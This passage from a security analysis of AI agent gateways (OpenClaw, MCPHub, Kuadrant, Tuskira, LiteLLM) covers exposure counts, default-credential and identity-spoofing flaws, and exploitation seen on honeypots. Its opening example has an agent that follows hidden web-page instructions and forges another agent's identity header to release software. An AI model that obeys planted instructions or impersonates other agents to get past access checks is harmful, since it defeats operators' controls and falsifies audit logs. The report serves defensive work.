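Even the earliest figure is uncertain. AppSec Adventures and Constantinescu both report hundreds of panels, Xcitium's *ClawdBot Security Flaw Exposes 900+ AI Gateways Worldwide* gives more than 900, and HackingPassion, a security blog, says O'Reilly found over 1,800 within seconds. The counts may come from searches on different days, since the number of installations was rising so fast.

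CyberDesserts compares the last two rows of the table and concludes that exposure fell by about 53% in six weeks as operators patched their systems or closed their ports. That may have happened, but the comparison doesn't establish it. The two figures come from different companies' scanners, and CyberDesserts itself says they measure different things. The March query also covered only port 18789 and three neighboring ports. In early February, *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026), a study from the threat-hunting company Hunt.io, had found many instances on the ordinary web ports 80 and 443, often behind reverse proxies. An operator who moved the dashboard from port 18789 to a reverse proxy on one of those ports would have dropped out of the March count while still being exposed to the internet, and would have been using the same arrangement that caused the January fault.

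The two Censys figures can't be reliably compared either, because the January query matched two page titles and the March query matched a software fingerprint on particular ports. They show the opposite trend, a tripling between January and March. Nobody has published a series that uses one method throughout, so the direction of the change after February remains unknown.

These totals count reachable instances, not open dashboards. A scanner can identify an instance by the dashboard's login page, but Censys says that most of the ones it saw still required a token. Some early summaries missed this distinction. The University of Hong Kong's security alert, *Hundreds of Exposed Clawdbot Gateways Leave API Keys and Private Chats Vulnerable*, describes more than 900 "unauthenticated instances", whereas Xcitium says only that many of the 900 had no authentication.

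O'Reilly came closest to counting the open instances, by examining some by hand. According to HackingPassion, eight were completely open, so any visitor could run commands and read the configuration. Another 47 had working authentication, and the rest fell somewhere in between. Fully open instances were therefore less than 15% of those he checked. There is no sign that he picked them at random, and the ones in between may also have leaked something. Still, treating every instance in the headline totals as unauthenticated would overstate the problem several times over.

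SecurityScorecard called 63% of the instances it observed vulnerable and said that 12,812, about a third, were open to remote code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the machine. An instance that requires a token can still be vulnerable if it runs an old version with a flaw that lets attackers bypass the token, and a fully updated instance can have authentication turned off. Online discussions have since misreported the 63% as the share of instances with no authentication. SecurityScorecard also linked 549 instances to earlier breaches, though that doesn't show that the intruders got in through OpenClaw.

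All the scans miss instances behind private tunnels. Censys mentions reports that many operators used Cloudflare's tunnel service for remote access, but has no figure for how many.

### What happened to the default afterwards

On January 26 the maintainers changed the fallback. Later that day, according to Fogel and Cohen, they removed mode "none", so a gateway without a credential could no longer admit anyone. This was the project's strictest position, and it lasted less than a month.

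OpenClaw next made it easier to comply by generating tokens automatically. In version 2026.2.12, according to the release notes (OpenClaw, 2026), the gateway would generate a token if the owner started the browser-control feature, through which the assistant operates a web browser, without authentication. Version 2026.2.19 extended this to the whole gateway. *Security: default gateway auth bootstrap and explicit mode none*, by the contributor gumadeiras, changed the startup code so that a gateway with nothing configured goes into token mode, generates a token and saves it in the configuration file. The release notes for that version confirm the change (OpenClaw, 2026).

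The same change restored mode "none" as an explicit option. In this mode, the gateway logs a warning that all connections are unauthenticated, and it will not start if it is also set to listen beyond the loopback address. If the configuration contains both a token and mode "none", the gateway ignores the token. This could surprise people, and one of the new tests confirms the behavior.

Just before gumadeiras's February change, a gateway with no credential was again resolving to mode "none", even though the January repair had removed that fallback. Unconfigured gateways were not necessarily open again, because the February change added the line that admits callers in mode "none". Until then, that mode may have led only to a refusal. The change also rewrote the project's FAQ answer for users who wanted an open loopback gateway, so that it required an explicit "none". The earlier answer was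 to delete the authentication settings from the configuration, which made sense under the old default.

The meaning of an unset configuration has therefore changed several times during 2026:

| Version or date | What an unset configuration does |
|---|---|
| Before January 26, 2026 | Mode "none": admits every caller |
| After the January 26 repairs | Token mode with no token: refuses every caller |
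| Just before 2026.2.19 | Resolves to "none" again, apparently without the code that admits callers |
| 2026.2.19 | Generates a token at startup and saves it |
| September 2026 documentation | Generates a token at startup and does not save it |

After the January repair, a fresh installation refused everyone, which was safe but useless. Generating a token solves this problem, and PraisonAI reached the same solution for its deploy command. OpenClaw goes further by requiring the token even from programs on the same machine. The FAQ heading "Why do I need a token on localhost now" suggests that some users were unhappy with the requirement. According to the FAQ, the token stops other local programs from calling the gateway. The project therefore no longer assumes that every program on the owner's machine acts for the owner.

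Any program able to read the configuration file could read the saved token, which stayed valid until somebody changed it. The temporary token that replaced it disappears at the next restart, and any client using it loses access. To keep ordinary use working, the gateway now prepares a separate credential for the same user's command-line program. Owners who connect other clients have to set a lasting token or password, or approve each device. The gateway rejects some careless choices of token or password, including blank values, the words "undefined" and "null", and the placeholder secrets printed in its own examples.

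OpenClaw still gives local connections some trust. Its *Configuration* page lists a setting called autoApproveLocal, on by default, that makes the gateway automatically approve new devices connecting from the same machine. The gateway now requires a token first, so a stranger who connects through a forwarder that adds no header still needs that token. If the owner has chosen mode "none", which removes this requirement, one such forwarder would be enough to recreate the January exposure, assuming the gateway still recognizes proxies only by their headers, as its documentation describes.

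Containers are the other exception. OpenClaw's *Security* page describes the defaults as conservative but says that container images deliberately depart from them by listening on an exposed address. According to the page on network exposure, the gateway binds to 0.0.0.0 when it detects that it is in a container and the operator has set no address. The configuration reference, in a copy from September 2026, still says that a container listens only on its own loopback address by default and is unreachable until the operator changes the setting. A reader who relied on that page would not expect the port to be open and protected only by the token.

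## MCPHub, Kuadrant and Tuskira: gateways that accept the caller's own claim

Suppose a company runs two agents behind one gateway: deploy-bot, which releases software, and docs-bot, which edits the help pages. The gateway denies every call that no rule permits, and the rules are correct:

```text
deploy-bot:   may call release_software
docs-bot:     may call edit_help_page
all others:   deny
```

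The gateway reads the caller's name from an identity header. One afternoon docs-bot opens a web page in which someone has hidden instructions for AI agents. It follows them and calls release_software with "deploy-bot" in the header. The policy engine looks up deploy-bot, finds the rule and permits the call. It has applied the right rule to the wrong caller, and the gateway then logs the wrong name:

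```text
14:02   caller=deploy-bot   tool=release_software   decision=allow
```

Anyone investigating the release will start with deploy-bot, find nothing wrong with it, and have no reason to look at docs-bot. A missing entry would at least have shown that the record was incomplete. Stricter rules would not have helped, because deploy-bot needs its permission to do its job. A policy's decisions are only as reliable as the identity the gateway gives it, and in each of the three gateways below, the caller could supply part or all of that identity.

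### MCPHub: a username in the web address

MCPHub is an open-source gateway that puts many MCP servers behind one address and can give each user a separate set of them. A client connects to a URL that contains a username, and the gateway keeps the connection open and sends its replies over it using Server-Sent Events (SSE).

The project's advisory, GHSA-wf8q-wvv8-p8jf, appears in full in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-42988 · Npm · @Samanhappy/Mcphub* (2026). It shows that MCPHub read the name from the path of the web address, not from a header. The difference hardly matters, since the caller writes both. In outline, the code did this:

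```text
name = the username in the web address
user = { username: name, password: "", isAdmin: false }
treat this user as the current user and continue
```

The function built the user record without checking the database for such a user. According to a comment beside it, a real implementation should check that the user exists and what permissions they have. The only other step before the connection handler was a limit on how often a caller could connect.

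MCPHub can require a bearer key, but the flaw affects any installation that doesn't, including those where the operator never set up keys. On these installations, strangers could connect without a key and use the address to choose which user they connected as. Requiring a key would have blocked outsiders, but an employee with a valid key could perhaps still have connected under a colleague's name, because nothing in the published code compares the name with the key.

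The Eresus Security Research Team, which reported the flaw, connected under the name of a nonexistent user and received a working session, which shows that the gateway accepted any name. The advisory also describes consequences that the team did not demonstrate. The team's session was in the "global" group and did not reach another user's private servers, and the advisory includes no reply to a tool call.

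Its statement that callers could impersonate administrators also needs qualifying, because the function always set isAdmin to false. A caller who used an administrator's name received whatever MCPHub grants by name, but any later code that tested the flag would have treated them as an ordinary user. The flaw is still serious because MCPHub uses the name to decide which private servers a session may reach. The advisory rates the flaw 9.1 out of 10.

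Positive Technologies' copy lists false audit records as a separate harm, since MCPHub logged every action under the name in the address. Honest callers could also have been logged under the wrong name, because MCPHub kept the current user in a single variable that all connections shared. A server that handles several people at once has to attach the user to each request instead. If Bob connected a moment after Alice, his name could replace hers before the gateway had finished with her request, and the gateway would then handle her call as his. The advisory does not demonstrate this second fault, but it follows from the design.

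GitLab's *GHSA-wf8q-wvv8-p8jf* (2026) lists 0.12.15 as the first fixed version. Neither record describes the fix, so an operator cannot tell from them whether it also removed the shared variable.

This flaw is easy to confuse with CVE-2025-13822, which CERT Polska (2026) published a month earlier. CVE-2025-13822 also let an unauthenticated caller act as other users, and CERT Polska attributes it to endpoints that lacked an authentication check. Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-40800 · Mcphub · Mcphub* (2025) describes an older flaw in the function that handles SSE connections.

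| Flaw | Published | Affected versions | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-11287 | October 5, 2025 | Up to 0.9.10 | Improper authentication of SSE connections |
| CVE-2025-13822 | April 14, 2026 | Before 0.11.0 | Some endpoints had no authentication check |
| GHSA-wf8q-wvv8-p8jf | May 14, 2026 | Before 0.12.15 | Username taken from the web address |

An operator who upgraded to 0.11.0 because of the April notice was still exposed to the flaw disclosed in May. The severity scores could also mislead someone who confused the two flaws. OSV's *GHSA-9vq7-9h42-j88h* (2026) rates CVE-2025-13822 at only 5.3, on the assumption that the attacker is on a neighboring network and can do limited damage.

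The descriptions of the two older flaws are too short to show how closely they relate to the newest one. But the function at fault in October 2025 is the one that the May 2026 code passed callers to after accepting their names. Three reports of missing authentication in about seven months suggest that the developers were adding checks one endpoint at a time. A gateway that authenticates every request before choosing an endpoint, apart from a short list of exceptions, refuses unauthenticated callers even at an endpoint the developers forgot.

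### Kuadrant: a header that skipped the session check

Kuadrant's MCP Gateway, which runs on Kubernetes, had a more careful design. A client receives a session token as a JSON Web Token (JWT), a common kind of signed token. A router validates the token and directs each request, and a broker enforces a signed list of what the caller may use.

The gateway also has to open sessions of its own with the servers behind it. For this it used a "hairpin", in which a request from the gateway goes back in through the gateway's own router. The router needed a way to recognize these internal requests, and GCVE's *GHSA-G53W-W6MJ-HRPP* (2026) describes the one it used:

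1. A request to start an MCP session arrives with a header, mcp-init-host, that names the server it is meant for.
2. The router compares another header, router-key, with a value that the gateway's components share.
3. If the two match, the router skips the session check and forwards the request to the server named in mcp-init-host.

The headers in effect marked a request as coming from the gateway itself, and the only evidence for this was a shared value that wasn't secret. If the operator had set no value, the program used a fixed string from its public source code. Where the project's Kubernetes controller managed the installation, the controller used part of the SHA-256 hash of an identifier that Kubernetes assigns to the gateway's configuration resource. Anyone with permission to read that resource could see the identifier and compute the same value. The controller also exposed the value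 by passing it to the program on the command line.

Anyone who could reach the router could exploit the fixed-string default, but to exploit the hash, an attacker first had to read the resource or the command line, which normally requires some access to the cluster. GitLab's *GHSA-g53w-w6mj-hrpp* (2026) gives a single score of 9.1, which assumes an attacker with no privileges and so fits the fixed string better than the hash. Even so, a hijacked agent inside the cluster might have had the necessary read permission, because administrators tend to grant read access more freely than write access.

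A request that passed the comparison could go to any server registered with the gateway, including outside ones such as GitHub Copilot's if the operator had connected them. The request never reached the broker, so the signed list of permissions had no effect. The advisory doesn't specify whether the gateway attached stored credentials to such requests. If it didn't, a server that required its own credential could still have refused them.

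The flaw affects all versions up to 0.6.1. In mid-June 2026, almost four weeks after the advisory, GitLab's database still listed no solution. The project's post *MCP Gateway 0.7 Release* mentions a critical security fix for the hairpin requests, which is almost certainly the fix for this flaw. An operator who relied on the database entry could have concluded that no fix was available.

Upgrading to version 0.7 also takes work. It renames a field in the resource that registers each MCP server, and operators have to delete and recreate their existing resources. It also replaces the header that carries the caller's signed permissions. The project calls the software a technical preview and expects such changes, but they may delay the security fix for anyone who has built on the older version.

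The developers could have avoided both weak defaults by generating a random value at installation and storing it where only the gateway's components could read it. PraisonAI and OpenClaw now generate their tokens at random. Accepting internal requests only on a separate port, closed to outside callers, would have given more protection, because anyone who couldn't reach that port couldn't have used a leaked value.

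### Tuskira: a valid key and a profile of the caller's choosing

A gateway can also authenticate callers properly and still leave them a choice that should belong to the operator. The security company Tuskira offers an open-source program, AI Agent Gateway, that sits in front of tools and model providers. According to Help Net Security's *AI Agent Gateway*, each request from an agent has to include a gateway key and name a profile. Every key belongs to a specific role and tenant (an organization or team sharing the installation), and the gateway verifies the key first. It then checks whether the profile may use the requested tool. If so, it attaches the real credential and forwards the call.

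If the operator doesn't bind a key to one profile, the gateway accepts whichever profile the caller names in a request header. Suppose the company in the opening example gives docs-bot an unbound key and tells it to use a "docs" profile. The gateway verifies the key, but docs-bot, or anyone who steals its key, can name the "deploy" profile and receive deploy-bot's permissions.

This default is less dangerous than MCPHub's because the caller needs a key. Tuskira's key also belongs to a tenant, which presumably keeps a thief out of other tenants' profiles. But agent keys leak easily. Help Net Security describes teams that copy credentials into the configuration of every agent, on each laptop and on the servers that build and test code. Binding a key to a profile limits the damage. Tuskira's sample profile for a build server allows a single tool, so a thief with a key bound to that profile could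 call only that tool.

The default also weakens the gateway's useful check on tool calls. The gateway hides forbidden tools from an agent, but it also checks every call as it arrives, so it can refuse a call even when someone has persuaded the agent to use a tool it was never shown. With an unbound key, this protection works only while the agent keeps naming the same profile. An agent that can run shell commands could send its own request naming a different profile.

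Nobody has issued an advisory for this, and it is better described as a documented default than as a flaw. An unbound key is convenient for a developer who wants one key for several agents with different profiles. The fail-closed alternative would be to refuse a key until someone binds it, with an explicit setting for keys meant to stay unbound. Tuskira took that approach with outgoing connections, which its gateway refuses to make to private and loopback addresses unless an exception allows it. The supplied Docker configuration includes such exceptions for local testing, and Tuskira tells operators to remove them on shared installations.

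### When a gateway can rely on an identity header

Identity headers remain common because they let an organization keep its sign-in system in one place. OpenClaw supports them in its trusted-proxy mode, where the gateway relies on the sign-in at a reverse proxy such as Pomerium, or nginx combined with a sign-in program. A forged header does far more harm in this mode than under the January repair to OpenClaw's loopback fault, because the header grants access, whereas the repair used forwarding headers only to remove local status.

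OpenClaw's *Trusted proxy auth*, a documentation page, tells operators not to use the mode if the proxy doesn't authenticate people, if any other route leads to the gateway, or if they are unsure whether the proxy replaces identity headers that visitors send. The September 2026 copy of OpenClaw's *Trusted proxy auth* sets out the checks on each request, which run in this order:

1. The connection must come from an address in the trustedProxies setting, and the forwarding headers must lead back to a visitor whose address isn't loopback.
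2. The gateway refuses connections from a loopback address unless the operator has turned on a setting called allowLoopback and also listed that address as a proxy.
3. It refuses connections from any other address that belongs to its own machine. If it cannot find out which addresses those are, it refuses as well.
4. The header with the user's name must be present and not blank, and so must any other header that the operator has marked as required.
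5. If the operator has listed the permitted users, the name must be on the list.

The third check is needed because a program on the gateway's machine could otherwise get around the second by connecting through the machine's office-network address. Most of these checks fail closed when something is missing. If an operator selects the mode but leaves trustedProxies empty, the gateway refuses every request. But if the list of users is empty, the gateway admits everyone the proxy has authenticated. OpenClaw's security audit command warns about this.

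The gateway also refuses to start in this mode if the operator has set a shared token. A program on the same machine could use that token to sign in without going through the proxy, and the gateway would have no verified name for it.

The gateway can't verify two of the conditions: whether the proxy is the only route in, and who wrote the header. If a signed-in employee adds an identity header with the administrator's name and the proxy passes it on unchanged, the gateway admits the employee as the administrator, because the connection comes from the right address, the header is present, and the name is on the list. The sample nginx configuration in OpenClaw's documentation prevents this by overwriting the header on every request with the name from the sign-in result.

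The address check also depends on which addresses the operator lists. Container addresses can change, so an operator may be tempted to list a whole range. Every other container in that range then counts as the proxy and can claim to be any user. The documentation advises listing only the proxies' own addresses.

OpenClaw has also mishandled forwarding headers. A proxy that appends to X-Forwarded-For leaves the caller's text at the left end. GitLab's *GHSA-2rgf-hm63-5qph* (2026) reports that OpenClaw used the left-most entry in security decisions. GitLab's *GHSA-844j-xrrq-wgh4* (2026), dated three weeks later, reports that OpenClaw could accept false loopback addresses in these headers as the visitor's real address. Both faults arose in installations with a properly listed proxy.

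Running the proxy on the same machine is riskier, because every local program connects from the same address as the proxy. Corgea's *OpenClaw*, a copy of a project advisory, reports that local programs could forge identity headers in such installations and lists 2026.5.18 as the fixed version. No patch can fully remove this risk while allowLoopback is on, because any local program able to connect can then impersonate the proxy, as the current documentation warns.

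### A signature that the gateway does not check

In May 2026, OpenClaw's documentation recommended limiting this local risk by requiring headers that only the proxy would send, such as a signed assertion. By September, it warned that required headers alone don't distinguish the proxy from another local program.

The documentation's example for Pomerium shows why. When someone signs in, Pomerium sends the gateway two headers. One contains the person's email address in plain text, and the other contains an assertion, a short statement about the user signed by Pomerium. The example configures OpenClaw to take the user's name from the email header and to require the assertion header.

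According to a later passage on the same page, OpenClaw checks only that the required headers are present and not blank. It does not verify the signature, though a reader could easily assume it does, because the comment beside the setting in the main example uses the phrase "proxy verification". An attacker at a trusted address could put any text in the assertion header and any email address in the email header, and OpenClaw would accept both. In a tutorial on using OpenClaw with Pomerium, iximiuz Labs describes the signed header as proof that a request came through Pomerium, but it can be proof only to a program that verifies it. The tutorial then explains that OpenClaw trusts the address of Pomerium's container and reads the plain email header.

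The setting still catches mistakes. If an administrator adds a route through the proxy and forgets to forward identity information, the gateway will refuse the request because the required header is missing. The setting offers little protection against someone who deliberately forges headers.

### Permissions that the caller declares

A caller in trusted-proxy mode can also send a header called x-openclaw-scopes, which lists the permissions the request should have. OpenClaw calls these permissions scopes. They include operator.read and operator.admin, for example. The effect of the header depends on the kind of connection:

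```text
WebSocket:  (scopes approved for the device
             + scopes granted to the verified user),
            reduced to those in the header, if there is one

HTTP:       the scopes in the header, if there is one;
            otherwise a default set that includes operator.admin
```

On the dashboard's WebSocket, the header can only take permissions away. On ordinary HTTP requests, the gateway accepts the caller's list as it stands, and a caller who sends no list becomes an administrator. (Some plugin routes have a narrower default, and a caller can use the header there to ask for more.)

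An operator who wants to give a colleague read-only access over HTTP therefore has to make the proxy add the scopes header and replace any copy the colleague sends. The security checklist in the documentation includes overwriting headers whose names begin with "x-forwarded-". The scopes header doesn't match that pattern, so an operator could follow the checklist and still let users choose their own permissions. The identityScopes setting grants scopes to particular users, but it has no effect on HTTP requests.

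This matches OpenClaw's general position that anyone authenticated as an operator is trusted. The default suits one person, or a few people who would trust each other with everything, but it grants too much access in an organization that expects employees to have different rights. The iximiuz Labs tutorial takes the same approach, with a proxy that adds operator.admin to every request it forwards.

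The WebSocket rules are stricter because the project had to repair them three times. Normally the owner approves each new device, a step called pairing, and the gateway records what that device may do. Some clients connected through the proxy without a device identity. OSV's *GHSA-48vw-m3qc-wr99* (2026) reports that such dashboard sessions could keep privileged scopes they had declared for themselves. The maintainers fixed this in version 2026.3.22, but OSV's *GHSA-g374-mggx-p6xc* (2026) explains that the fix missed clients other than the dashboard. Version 2026.3.31 covered them.

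A third path remained, in which the gateway accepted the scopes a new device requested before anyone had approved the device, according to GitLab's *GHSA-qjpc-qf9m-xwmr* (2026). Corgea's *OpenClaw* entry adds that a restricted user could obtain operator.admin this way and keep it until the connection closed or the gateway checked it again. Version 2026.5.18 fixed the flaw. SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-53821* identifies the x-openclaw-scopes header as the attack vector, although the advisory refers only to scopes that the client declared.

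In all three cases, the proxy correctly identified the user, but the gateway then wrongly let the user state their own permissions. Tuskira's unbound keys have the same weakness.

### Ranking the designs by what an attacker must control

The cases suggest an order for four ways of telling a gateway who is calling, from the easiest to abuse to the hardest:

| Design | What an attacker must control | Whom the attacker can impersonate |
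|---|---|---|
| Bare header, or a name in the web address | Any machine that can reach the gateway | Anyone |
| Header accepted only from a known proxy address | The proxy, another program at its address, or a route through the proxy that keeps the caller's own header | Anyone |
| Signed assertion that the gateway verifies | The signing key, or a stolen assertion that is still valid | Anyone, with the key; one user, with a stolen assertion |
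| Identity derived from the credential itself | One caller's credential | That caller |

MCPHub without a bearer key belongs in the first row. Kuadrant's hairpin requests added a shared value to a bare header, which would have been an obstacle if the value had been secret. With the built-in string, an attacker needed no more than in the first row. OpenClaw's trusted-proxy mode belongs in the second row. Requiring Pomerium's assertion doesn't move it to the third, because OpenClaw never verifies the assertion's signature.

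A gateway that does verify an assertion doesn't have to rely on the address it came from, because a program that has taken over the proxy's address can't produce a valid signature without the key. The gateway must also check that the assertion is recent and that the signer intended it for this gateway, or an attacker could reuse one from elsewhere. The section on the MCP authorization rules explains how to do these checks.

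In the last row, the gateway uses the credential to look up the caller's name in its own records. A Tuskira key bound to one profile works this way for permissions. In the opening example, docs-bot would present its own key, and the gateway would find "docs-bot" recorded beside it. The request would either have no field where docs-bot could write "deploy-bot", or the gateway would ignore that field. The policy engine would then refuse the release, and the log would record the attempt under docs-bot's name.

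The order of the last two rows depends on whether the operator worries more about how easily a key could be stolen or how much damage the theft would do. A signing key can sit on one well-guarded machine, while agents' keys are often scattered across laptops, so an attacker may well find it easier to steal an agent's key. But that key would let the attacker impersonate only that agent, whereas the signing key would let them impersonate any user. Where agents have very different permissions, as deploy-bot and docs-bot do, limiting the damage from one theft probably matters more.

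Any of the four designs produces a more useful log if the gateway records how it learned the caller's name. An entry could include the address the connection came from and an identifier for the credential, but must never include the credential itself. If docs-bot and deploy-bot run on different machines, an investigator who sees deploy-bot's name beside docs-bot's address has reason to check docs-bot's machine.

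## LiteLLM: a published default key and a failed check that let callers in

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that gives programs a single interface to more than 100 model providers. It stores a key for each provider, so an organization's applications and agents need only a LiteLLM key. It can also forward agents' tool calls to MCP servers. According to Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (2026), the security company Wiz found LiteLLM in roughly a third of the cloud environments it had data on.

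LiteLLM identifies callers by their keys, so a caller can't impersonate someone just by supplying their name, as MCPHub's callers could. But a key check protects the gateway only if outsiders don't know the key, the gateway refuses callers whose keys fail the check, and the request it checks is the same one it carries out. In 2026, researchers found LiteLLM gateways that failed on each of these points.

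### The key in the setup guide

LiteLLM administrators authenticate with a master key. They can issue "virtual" keys with spending limits to teams, so that nobody has to share the master key. LiteLLM's quickstart guides use sk-1234 as the master key throughout, and Wiz says installations made with Docker Compose or Python's package installer, pip, still come with that value.

Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to Turn LiteLLM's Connection-Test Into a Key-Exfiltration Channel* describes tests of one administrative function on gateways with different settings:

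| Master key on the gateway | What the caller sends | Result |
|---|---|---|
| sk-1234 | sk-1234 | Admitted |
| None | No key | Admitted |
| None | A random key | Admitted |

LiteLLM's check works correctly on the gateway with sk-1234. It admits a caller whose key matches, but that caller may have copied the key from the public documentation. The gateway with no master key has the same missing-credential fault as PraisonAI. If an operator notices the weak key and deletes it without setting another, the gateway goes from admitting anyone who knows sk-1234 to admitting everyone.

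In February 2026, Wiz tested 3,074 LiteLLM gateways reachable from the internet and found that 294 (9.6%) accepted sk-1234 and 191 required no authentication. The 294 include the 191, according to Expert Insights. Zenity's tests showed that a gateway with no master key accepts any key, including sk-1234, which explains the overlap. The other 103 gateways (3.4%) presumably had sk-1234 as their actual master key, and the scans for open servers described earlier would have missed them.

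Some of the 294 may have been decoys. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* describes attacks on the company's honeypots, including LiteLLM instances that used sk-1234, and other researchers may well run similar ones. Like the earlier scans, this one missed internal gateways, where operators may be more likely to keep a sample key.

Zenity tested the function that administrators use to check that LiteLLM can connect to a provider. A caller can name one of the gateway's stored keys and supply a web address, and LiteLLM sends the key to that address. Someone who knows only the sample key can therefore collect the stored keys.

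LiteLLM also lets administrators create routes that forward requests to any address. These can include the internal service from which a cloud machine obtains its own credentials. Wiz considers this intended behavior where administrators are trusted, but a published master key makes every reader of the documentation an administrator. (A separate fault in LiteLLM's roles, CVE-2026-35029, let even read-only accounts change administrators' settings, as Zenity Labs' *A Read-Only Account is All it Takes to Own a LiteLLM Server* explains.)

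Severity scores can understate how dangerous a flaw is. CVE-2026-59821 concerns LiteLLM's guardrails, which are checks on what goes into and comes out of a model. Before version 1.82.0, an administrator could register a guardrail written in Python, and LiteLLM would run it without the restrictions it applied when testing guardrails. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3478* (2026) rates this flaw at only 2.1 out of 10, assuming that the attacker already has high privileges. But the same record notes that LiteLLM could treat any caller as an administrator if the operator had set no master key. According to Wiz, an attacker who found the default key unchanged needed only one request to run code as root, the most powerful account, inside LiteLLM's container.

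Attackers already try the default key, sk-1234. On Wiz's honeypots, some used it to ask the connected model for its name. Wiz thinks the answer helped them decide whether to steal the provider's key, run their own work at the owner's expense or move on. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to use LiteLLM's Guardrail Tester to Run Code* reports 569 requests to another administrative function between April 15 and May 24, 2026, each containing a guess at the master key. A few persistent scanners could have sent all of them.

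Upgrading LiteLLM doesn't replace a key that the operator has already set. OffSeq's *LiteLLM (48K stars) ships with master API key sk-1234*, a copy of a forum post, says that version 1.86.0 still didn't check for the sample key at startup. The source is weak but fits Wiz's account from September. LiteLLM could generate a random key at installation, as PraisonAI and OpenClaw do, or reject the sample key from its own examples, as OpenClaw does. Rejecting it would stop some working installations at their next upgrade, which may make a project hesitate, but anyone who can reach those installations can already administer them.

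A strong key can also be exposed. According to The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM*, on May 27, 2026, someone on the LiteLLM project published a configuration file containing the master key to an installation of its experimental Agent Platform. The team flagged the exposed keys for revocation but never revoked the master key.

On October 10, an attacker used that key to obtain a GitHub token with owner access to all the project's code. Eleven days later, the attacker released a malicious LiteLLM version, 1.107.0, which was downloaded about 49,000 times. The Python package index quarantined it within two hours. The attacker had the right key, and nothing in the project's account of the incident suggests that the platform's key check malfunctioned.

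### A rejected key that opened the MCP tools

A strong master key did not protect against CVE-2026-59822, which arose because LiteLLM's MCP endpoint used the Authorization header for two purposes. The bearer token in that header could be a LiteLLM key, which the gateway had to check itself, or an OAuth token that LiteLLM was supposed to pass to the MCP server behind the gateway for checking.

LiteLLM first tried the token as one of its own keys. Corgea reproduces the code that handled the result, before and after the repair. In outline:

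```text
open:    caller = check_key(token)
         if the check fails with 401 or 403:
             caller = UserAPIKeyAuth()        (an empty record)
         forward the call

closed:  caller = check_key(token)
         if the check fails with 401 or 403:
             if every target server is set to use OAuth:
                 caller = UserAPIKeyAuth()
             else:
                 refuse(request)
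         forward the call
```

HTTP's standard refusal codes are 401, for a caller who hasn't authenticated, and 403, for one who isn't allowed in. In the open version, LiteLLM treated a refusal as a sign that the token was intended for another server, so it created an empty authentication record and forwarded the call. Any made-up token worked, and Wiz found that a single character was enough.

The key check finished and correctly rejected the token, but the surrounding code discarded the rejection. Only a 401 or 403 triggered the fallback, so the code created an empty record only for callers the check had rejected. This differs from a policy engine crash, discussed below, which leaves the gateway without an answer.

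In the code that Corgea reproduces, LiteLLM's fallback applied only to requests that carried an Authorization header, so a tester had to send a wrong key to find the flaw. A request with no key would have exposed PraisonAI's "serve agents" flaw, but LiteLLM may well have refused it as expected.

Accounts differ on how much an intruder could reach. Wiz describes unrestricted access through MCP. Expert Insights, reporting on Wiz's September 9 analysis, limits this to tools an organization had configured for open access. An operator who chose that setting probably meant to admit anyone with a LiteLLM key, but the flaw also admitted people without one.

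The empty record didn't make the intruder an administrator, so the intruder couldn't use it to register a malicious guardrail. The harm depended on the tools behind the gateway.

Since version 1.84.0, LiteLLM has worked out which MCP servers a request is for before deciding whether to use the fallback. According to Corgea, the tests added with the repair require LiteLLM to refuse the request in three situations:

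- A target server uses an API key, a password or some other method instead of OAuth.
- LiteLLM can't identify the target server.
- The request is for several servers and at least one of them doesn't use OAuth.

LiteLLM still has the fallback for servers that use OAuth, because their users need it. It forwards those calls without verifying the caller and relies on the MCP server to reject a bad token. If an operator marked a server as using OAuth but the server required no authentication, like some that Zhou and colleagues found, a made-up token would presumably work. If each kind of token had its own header, LiteLLM would at least not have to infer which kind the caller had sent.

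OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3479* (2026), a copy of the project's advisory, recommends that operators who can't upgrade at once disable the MCP routes or block /mcp/ and related addresses at a reverse proxy. Blocking only addresses that begin with /mcp/ would leave others open, because LiteLLM also accepts addresses with the server's name first and "mcp" second.

### How good is the evidence of exploitation?

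Expert Insights dates the fixed version to April 2026, but the CVE record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-59822* (2026), did not appear until July 8. In the meantime, anyone who studied LiteLLM's public source code could find the fix and work out the flaw, while operators who waited for a CVE number had no notice of it.

Wiz says its honeypots recorded exploitation on July 7, the day before the CVE record appeared. On July 9, CISA marked exploitation as "none" in its part of the record, but later changed that assessment. On September 2, it added the flaw to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog.

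The example that Wiz published is weaker evidence than it first appears, because it shows someone sending a single-character token to the address that lists the gateway's models, not to one of the MCP addresses where the flaw lies. A person looking for gateways with no master key could send the same request. Wiz may have recorded other requests that it didn't publish, and CISA's decision suggests that better evidence exists. Still, neither Wiz nor Expert Insights identifies an organization that attackers entered through this flaw.

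To find out whether this happened to them, operators can search for a failed key check followed by a successful tool call. Corgea recommends this search because the advisory lists no suspicious addresses or files to look for.

### Is CVE-2026-12773 a different flaw?

A nearly identical report has its own CVE number, CVE-2026-12773. Eric-c (2026), in *litellm <= 1.59.8 Improper Authentication (CWE-287)*, describes the same file, the same mishandling of 401 and 403 and the same empty record. The report, submitted on April 23, adds that the MCP server behind the gateway must have the allow_all_keys setting turned on, a condition the advisory for CVE-2026-59822 doesn't state. This setting is probably what Expert Insights means by "open access".

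The records list different versions, which is the best reason to think there were two flaws. Eric-c's report covers versions up to 1.59.8, and Red Hat says in CVE-2026-12773 that upgrading to 1.81.16 fixes the problem. CVE-2026-59822 affects every version before 1.84.0. If Red Hat is right, some other flaw must have remained after 1.81.16.

Corgea's excerpt of the code from before 1.84.0, however, contains the step that Eric-c describes, so 1.81.16 is unlikely to have removed it. The two catalog entries most likely describe one fault that two parties found independently, though none of these records lists one as a duplicate of the other. Wiz says it discovered CVE-2026-59822 itself.

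Severity scores don't help to separate the two vulnerabilities. Red Hat lists two scores for CVE-2026-12773, 7.3 and 9.8. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-59822* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives a score of 8.2 on the same version 3 scale, which falls between them.

Operators who upgraded to LiteLLM 1.81.16 because of Red Hat's notice were still running a version that CVE-2026-59822 affects.

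### Checking one address and serving another

In CVE-2026-49468, LiteLLM could run the key check correctly but apply it to the wrong page. Some gateway addresses, such as a sign-in page, need no key, while others are only for administrators. LiteLLM therefore has to work out which address a caller wants before it can decide whether to allow the request.

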